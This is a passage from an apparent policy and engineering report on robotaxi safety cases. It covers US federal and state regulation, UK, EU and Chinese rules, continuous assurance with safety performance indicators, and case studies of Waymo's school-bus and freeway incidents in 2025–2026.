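The thresholds are an injury that needs "medical attention" or damage that leads to a vehicle being towed. The Alliance complains that the injury threshold could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage, and that a minor sensor fault can make an automated car undrivable. It wants these thresholds replaced with the ones in NHTSA's Standing General Order.

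A low reporting threshold produces trivial reports, but a crash with minor injuries can expose a serious fault, as Cruise's collision with a Prius did in 2022.

Consumer Reports wants each report under any American version to state whether the car had left its ODD, whether a remote assistant was involved and whether the car had started to move to a minimal risk condition. It also wants companies to report their mileage.

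### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

On 5 February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced H.R. 7390, a bill that would make safety cases compulsory across the United States. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar a manufacturer from selling an ADS, or a vehicle equipped with one, unless it had developed a safety case. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the ADS.

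The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the ADS does not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It would describe the hardware, software, backup systems and ODD. It would also include the hazard analyses, safety results and acceptance criteria, and explain how the ADS responds to a potential crash.

The manufacturer would have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. For a robotaxi, these are:

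- It performs the whole driving task within its ODD and recognises the boundaries.
- It detects vulnerable road users who are likely to be nearby and responds appropriately.
- It does the same for other relevant objects and events, such as emergency vehicles and school buses.
- It can comply with state and local traffic laws.
- It safely reaches a minimal risk condition when necessary.
- It notices when the conditions of its ODD no longer hold, and responds.
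- Its manufacturer has a cybersecurity plan.

The bill's definition of vulnerable road users includes pedestrians, cyclists, people in wheelchairs and motorcyclists, so a developer would have to address both the person on the exit crossing and an oncoming motorcycle. But the bill sets no detection rate and leaves "appropriately" undefined. It allows NHTSA to define the term but doesn't require it to.

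The bill also does not define "version". If every software update counts, a developer that releases one each month would need 12 safety cases a year. If only major releases count, a small change to the turning speed could go unreviewed even though it invalidates the evidence on gaps.

Under the bill, NHTSA would see a safety case only if it asked for one. The Center for Auto Safety objects that nothing in the bill requires manufacturers to submit their cases routinely, and the text supports this reading. The bill also contains no approval step and does not require independent review. Consumer Reports had the same worry about a global technical regulation (GTR) adopted under American self-certification, warning of "unreviewed self-attestations".

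In its comments on the UN draft, the Alliance makes the industry's case for review on request. It argues that reviewing documents and auditing companies suits self-certification better than approval before launch does, can cover more vehicles, and lets NHTSA concentrate on problems that appear on the road. It also argues that waiting for a regulator could delay software that prevents injuries.

The argument about workload is sound, because if ten developers each produced 12 cases a year, NHTSA would have 120 to read, each possibly hundreds of pages long. But if it requested one a month at random, it would have only a 10 per cent chance of seeing any particular seriously flawed case. Routine submission would at least let NHTSA select cases by their contents, such as all those that add turns across traffic to the ODD. Neither a shortage of reviewers nor a fear of delay justifies leaving the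 documents with the manufacturer.

Manufacturers also worry about lawsuits. The Alliance warns that lawyers could obtain safety cases and use them as evidence, and it wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. This risk affects the quality of the cases, because a developer that records an untested situation, such as a motorcycle hidden in a van's headlights, also creates evidence that an injured motorcyclist's lawyer could use. Legal protection might encourage candour, but it could also prevent injured people from finding out what the company knew.

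The bill would improve crash data by requiring manufacturers to report their automated mileage every quarter. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo, if the public data included the mileage. The requirement would end five years after NHTSA issued the rule.

Under the bill, a manufacturer would have to report a serious crash within 30 days of the crash or ten days of learning about it, whichever is later. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the dragging, eight days before Cruise's report would have been due under this deadline. States could no longer demand their own reports of these crashes, though they could get access to the federal data.

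### Federal guidance and state permits

Existing federal safety standards don't explicitly address driverless vehicles. Because federal law requires these standards to be objective and measurable, the Alliance argues that a requirement to write a safety case, which concerns documents and not vehicle performance, belongs in a separate regulation. H.R. 7390 would instead direct NHTSA to put that requirement in a safety standard.

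NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on possible chapters about safety cases, safety management systems, driving competencies and behaviour after a crash. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Developers can ignore voluntary guidance, so it won't give NHTSA the power to reject a weak case. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) also asked to extend its crash reporting requirements for three years, in a shorter form.

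State rules vary much more. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) sorts state requirements as of January 2026 into three groups. Georgia and North Carolina rely on existing law, vehicle registration and insurance. Arizona and Washington also require companies to submit a plan for dealing with police, certify their own compliance and report after deployment. California, Texas, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia require a permit or other authorisation first.

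Waymo's robotaxis in Atlanta, Phoenix and San Francisco operate under three different levels of state oversight. Permit rules also vary. Texas has required authorisation only since September 2025 and does not define an operational design domain (ODD), while Washington, D.C. still requires a human safety operator in the vehicle.

Ahsan and colleagues describe California's programme as the most elaborate. A robotaxi company needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which examines the technology and the vehicle, and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service. The state has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment, so a company has to apply again before it removes the driver.

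California also grants permission for a specific ODD, so the state can refuse part of a request, such as operation in dense fog, and allow the rest. Cities have very little say in these decisions. Waymo had to get the DMV's approval for its larger ODD in November 2025.

H.R. 7390 might weaken this system. It would bar states from prohibiting the sale or introduction of an ADS if the manufacturer has developed a safety case, even if no one has reviewed it. States would keep control of traffic laws, registration, insurance and congestion, but the bill does not list operating permits, so a court might have to decide whether the DMV could still refuse a permit. In a survey cited by Consumer Reports, 52 per cent of American adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how these vehicles operate, and 21 per cent did not.

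### Britain, the European Union and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The Act defines safely as to an "acceptably safe standard" and legally as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This avoids the problem with the UN draft's absolute ban on causing collisions, but still requires someone to decide what is acceptable.

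The Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to improve road safety in Great Britain. A fleet that replaced many bad drivers could meet the second aim but fail the first if it drove less well than a careful driver. The Act also requires each authorised vehicle to have a company responsible for how it drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

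*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the EU's type approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and its current version dates from March 2026. The rules combine performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer. These documents are close to a safety case, since they must demonstrate that the ADS poses no unreasonable safety risks to the vehicle's occupants or other road users throughout its lifetime. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its own system soon after the regulation is adopted.

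China published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and trucks, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the GTR and add more detailed provisions. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that these provisions include minimum safety levels for each level of automation and standardised test scenarios.

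Standardised scenarios give authorities a clear reason to reject a car that fails, but developers can tune their software to pass those scenarios, so authorities also need the developer's wider evidence of safety.

### Who can refuse, and what they need to know

| Rules | Who sees the evidence | Who judges it | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The approval authority, before sale | The authority that grants approval | Type approval |
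| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The approval authority, before sale | The approval authority | Type approval |
| Britain's 2024 Act | The government, before authorisation | The Secretary of State | Authorisation, which the government can later withdraw |
| California permits | State agencies, with the application | The DMV and the Public Utilities Commission | A permit, or part of the requested ODD |
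| US federal law now | NHTSA, if it investigates | The manufacturer, before sale | Nothing before sale; NHTSA can order a recall |
| H.R. 7390 as introduced | NHTSA, on request | The manufacturer, before sale | Nothing before sale; NHTSA could seek penalties or a recall |

The power to refuse approval is useful only if the authority knows what is wrong. If a developer left failed night tests out of its safety case, a type approval authority would lack information it needed, as California's officials did after a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian.

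Authorities can reduce this risk by asking for the underlying records. For the turn across traffic, an assessor could request the full list of simulated and track runs for the release, including those the developer excluded, and compare the totals with the safety case. If the list has 400 night runs and the safety case includes only 360, the developer has to explain why the other 40 are missing before it gets approval.

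## Updating the safety case after deployment

When a regulator approves a robotaxi, the evidence covers one software release on the roads as they were at the time. The developer soon changes the software, and the roads and other people's driving change too. Continuous assurance means monitoring whether the safety case's claims still hold after launch and revising the case when the system or its surroundings change.

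### From a breach to a revised argument

Continuous assurance is a repeating cycle. In a hypothetical example, the safety case for a turn across traffic assumes that oncoming drivers don't exceed 60 km/h.

1. Monitor: the cars record every turn in which an oncoming driver has to brake hard.
2. Detect: the number of these turns in one week passes a limit that the developer set before launch.
3. Trace: engineers find that most of the events happened at three junctions where drivers often do 70 km/h, so the assumption about speed is false there.
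4. Restrict or correct: the developer sends its cars around those junctions, then changes the software to wait for longer gaps.
5. Gather new evidence: engineers repeat the gap tests at 70 km/h, which raises the required sight distance from 92 to 107 metres.
6. Approve: the people who approved the original case review the new assumption and the test results before the cars return.

Companies restrict where and when their cars drive before they fix the software, because a detour takes hours to arrange and new software can take weeks. For example, when Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads, every affected car had tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still in development (NHTSA, 2026).

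A structured argument makes the third step much easier. If the assumption about speed is linked to the claims about gaps and sight distance, engineers can follow the links to the tests they need to repeat, rather than having to guess from the test reports alone.

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases" in 2015 as a way to do this tracing routinely. Engineers identify the parts of the argument they are least sure of, attach monitors to them, analyse the data and respond by changing the system or the argument. Software can do some of this, such as marking a claim as doubtful when a count passes its limit, but a person still has to decide whether new evidence is good enough to restore the claim.

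*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes a life cycle for the safety argument. During development, engineers adapt a general template to one vehicle and its ODD by filling it in, deleting what does not apply and adding what is missing. After launch, they maintain the argument. When a limit is breached, they analyze the root cause, then either recalibrate the limit and the assumptions behind it or change the structure of the argument. If the template itself lacked a claim, they also correct it for later projects. New laws, standards and incidents can also prompt a revision.

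The paper's example is a driverless truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. One claim in the safety case is that the truck correctly recognises heavy snow, and the developer monitors how often it fails to. If it fails too often, the developer might narrow the ODD or change the sensors, and would then update the argument to match. The truck can't count the snowfalls it failed to recognise, so the developer needs a second source of data, such as weather stations or people who review the video. Counting missed pedestrians also requires a second source.

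Recalibration is the riskier response. Loba and colleagues expect that many breaches early in commercial service will call only for new limits, which is plausible because some of the first limits will be guesses. But raising a limit is the easiest way to silence an alarm, so the developer should have a reason for raising it that does not depend on the alarm. For example, the developer may have set the limit on hard braking by assuming that one hard-braking event in 100 ends in a collision. If its records show one in 1,000, it has grounds for a higher limit.

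The paper also requires the argument to stay valid the whole time the vehicle is in service. Taken strictly, this means the developer can't wait to find the root cause before acting. Between the breach and the repair, it has to restrict the cars or show that the claim still holds without the doubtful part.

### How a weekly limit works

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity tied to a claim in the safety case. Each SPI has a threshold, and a breach of that threshold shows that the claim may be false. UL 4600 uses SPIs to check claims while vehicles are in service. The average time passengers wait for a car is not an SPI, because no safety claim depends on it.

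Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxis force an oncoming driver to brake hard no more than once per million miles, and the fleet drives two million miles a week. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the fleet will average two events a week. The chance of k events in a week is then:

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!

If the claim is true, the chance of six or more events in a week is about 1.7 per cent, so a week with six events is a good reason to investigate. This figure is not the chance that the claim is true, which also depends on the other evidence for it.

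The developer can set the alarm at six events, or at eight to have fewer false alarms:

| True rate per million miles | Chance of an alarm each week, set at six | Chance of an alarm each week, set at eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.001% |
| 1 (the limit) | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 21% | 5% |
| 3 | 55% | 26% |

A fleet exactly at the limit would set off the lower alarm a little less than once a year. That is tolerable for one SPI, but a developer with 200 SPIs, all at their limits, would have more than three false alarms a week, and its engineers would probably start to ignore them. A fleet with half the permitted rate would have a false alarm about once every 32 years, so the best way to avoid false alarms is to build cars that stay well below their limits.

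If a new release doubled the rate to two per million miles, the lower alarm would sound after about five weeks on average and the higher one after about 20. By then the fleet would have forced nearly 80 drivers to brake hard.

Counting events over a longer period helps to detect small changes. If the true rate is at the limit, fifteen or more events in four weeks would also occur by chance about 1.7 per cent of the time. An alarm set at fifteen events has a 63 per cent chance of catching a doubled rate within the four weeks. That is almost the same as four weekly checks with the alarm set at six, but with about a quarter of the false alarms. A developer that looked only at four-week totals could take longer to notice a severe fault, so it makes sense to watch both weekly and four-week totals.

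### Harms too rare to count

None of this works for pedestrian injuries, because they are too rare. At the rate in Waymo's crash data, the hypothetical fleet would have about one every 20 weeks, so a doubled rate could go unnoticed for years. Favarò and colleagues accept that it will take several years to gain high confidence from observed harm.

Developers therefore count events that are more frequent than injuries and tend to precede them, such as detecting a pedestrian late or braking harder than planned for one. These counts can reveal changes within weeks, but using them assumes that fewer late detections mean fewer injuries. The safety case has to support that assumption with evidence, and the assumption may hold for only some kinds of injury. For example, a count of late detections would not have exposed the fault in Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre in San Francisco in 2023.

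Some events, such as a car driving off with a person underneath it, are serious enough that a single occurrence should start a review. A developer does not need a threshold to judge that such an event is unacceptable.

### Which old evidence still applies

A developer that repeated every test after every change could hardly release anything. One that repeated none would rely on evidence about a car that no longer exists. It has to decide test by test, and for the turn across traffic the result might be:

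| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that probably still applies |
|---|---|---|
| New software release | Prediction tests, simulated and track turns | Surveys of the view at each junction, speeds of other traffic |
| New vehicle | Detection distances, braking, time to clear the oncoming lane | Speeds of other traffic, junction surveys |
| New city | Junction surveys, traffic speeds, behaviour of pedestrians, local road rules | Braking and hardware reliability, if the climate is similar |
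| New traffic behaviour | Assumptions about speed, prediction and gap tests | Detection distances, junction surveys |

Traffic behaviour is the easiest of these changes to miss, because the developer did not make it and no engineer will announce it.

Waymo handles changes through a process that Favarò and colleagues call its safety determination lifecycle. Four choices set the context for each round of development: the vehicle, the way the service operates, the ODD and the number of cars or miles Waymo wants to approve. At the end of the round, Waymo holds a readiness review to predict how that configuration will perform on the road. After launch, monitoring shows whether the car meets the targets on which the approval was based, and confidence grows as the cars drive more miles. Each decision covers one configuration, so a change to any of the four choices should lead to a new decision.

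The review combines results for the new release with road data from earlier ones. It also covers the people and procedures around the car, including whether Waymo can monitor the fleet and respond to events as they happen. Reviewers get a discussion of how strong each method's results are, and this should cover how far the old data still apply. Favarò and colleagues give no rule for how much weight the old data should have.

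One way to justify reusing road data is to run the old and new releases on the same recorded turns. But the collision rate can rise even if the releases behave identically in almost all of them. Suppose they differ in 10 of 10,000 turns, and the old release had one collision in 20 million turns. If one in 10,000 of the turns that changed now ends in a collision, that adds one collision per 10 million turns, which triples the rate. Testing the ten turns that differ would almost certainly not reveal this, so the engineers need many more turns of the kind that changed.

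Developers also have to check the components they didn't edit, because these can behave differently when their inputs change. This happened in Waymo's cars around school buses.

### School buses, September 2025 to November 2026

When a school bus displays its stop signals, drivers in Texas must stop and remain stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on while the signals were still active.

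Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, widely deployed by mid-September, changed how the ADS predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, the ADS sometimes classified its own car as blocking the bus it had stopped for, and moved off to get out of the way. The features were older than the release and had not caused this before. An engineer who retested only the predictions could have found them improved and approved the release.

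On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed the bus's extended stop arm. This was the first known event of its kind, and nobody had issued a ticket for it. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. All the affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first event.

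People outside the company noticed the problem at about the same time. In September, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus, according to The Robot Report. Media reports prompted the federal investigation that opened on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. The board's review included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo said it knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

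The Austin school district disagreed. It had counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the roll-out took 12 days, but that can't explain the later ones. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the district had documented 23 incidents and that they had continued after the recall.

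One of the later incidents had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle in its direction to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The account is preliminary, and the investigation continues.

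On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

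Both accounts could be accurate, because the fix may have removed the fault Waymo found in October while cars kept passing school buses for other reasons. The safety case depends on the claim that the car stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals, and a remote assistant's mistake makes that claim false, just as a faulty prediction does. Before accepting the fix, a reviewer should have asked for tests of the whole encounter, including the assistant's answer. One possible remedy is to require a second opinion whenever an assistant's answer would send the car past what might be a school bus.

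Eight months without a citation is only modest evidence that Waymo's cars stop properly for school buses, because a violation is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. A better safety performance indicator (SPI) would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car moves off too early. Footage from the buses would reveal encounters in which the car never recognised the signals. If the fleet then met 3,000 stopped buses without an error, Waymo could say with 95 per cent confidence that its cars fail in fewer than one encounter in 1,000.

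Waymo also argued in its recall report that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians. This ability lowers the risk, but a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any driver to stop. The comparison with human drivers is also a weak defence, because five of them broke the law in Austin that morning, and the law exists to protect children from such drivers.

The monitoring worked reasonably well, since it detected the first event without a complaint. The recall report does not mention any restriction on service while the engineers worked on the fix. Education Week reported that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Agreeing would have meant suspending service for a few hours on school days, and would have removed most of the risk.

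### Freeway service in 2026

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to recognise freeway ramp closure signs and drove into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing the events on 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Quartz (2026) reported that the committee cut back freeway operations while engineers worked on the problem. But cars were still driving on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, and on 18 May seven of them drove around traffic cones and through lanes where construction was under way. The problems with ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in California both undermine the claim that the car stays out of closed lanes. After the April events, Waymo needed evidence for that claim in every city where its cars used freeways.

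Waymo paused its freeway service in May, and its Safety Board authorised a recall on 8 June. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the cars began to return at the end of July. According to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Waymo had by then updated the software to handle construction and emergency road closures better.

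On 5 November, 99 days after Holt's report, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

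California's DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covers both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson said the new incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May.

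Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents in November involved no injuries or collisions. The company also paused freeway service in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists those markets as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continued to offer rides on ordinary streets.

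The DMV has the better argument. Three incursions without a collision are weak evidence about the danger to workers, because even if one incursion in five ended in a collision, three would pass without one about half the time. Waymo's low crash rates add little support to its case, since its human benchmark leaves out freeways. The company had also told regulators once before that it was correcting this fault.

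Potter reports that Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They may be rare per mile, but they come in clusters. The weekly SPI calculation treats events as independent, but the seven cars in May ran the same software and met similar conditions. When one car misreads a closure, the next car to arrive is likely to misread it too. Waymo could therefore count closures instead of cars and, after the first incursion, reroute every other car. If the three cars in Burlingame arrived some minutes apart, rerouting might have kept two of them out.

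The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Including emergency vehicles is sensible, because a fix aimed only at construction zones would not have helped at the traffic break. By 18 November the DMV had given no timeline.

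The DMV has not published a figure for "reliably". If the DMV wanted the same standard as in the school bus example, Waymo would again need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Waymo can collect some of these safely because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Any time a specialist takes over to keep the car out of a closure should count as a failure. The encounters should include different signs, barriers and police vehicles, some of which the engineers did not use when they developed the fix, because driving past the same row of cones 3,000 times would not be enough.

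The DMV could also let the cars return in stages, starting with the hours when road crews close the fewest lanes. That would protect workers, but the cars would meet few closures, so a clean record from those hours would be weak evidence that they are safe during the rest of the day.
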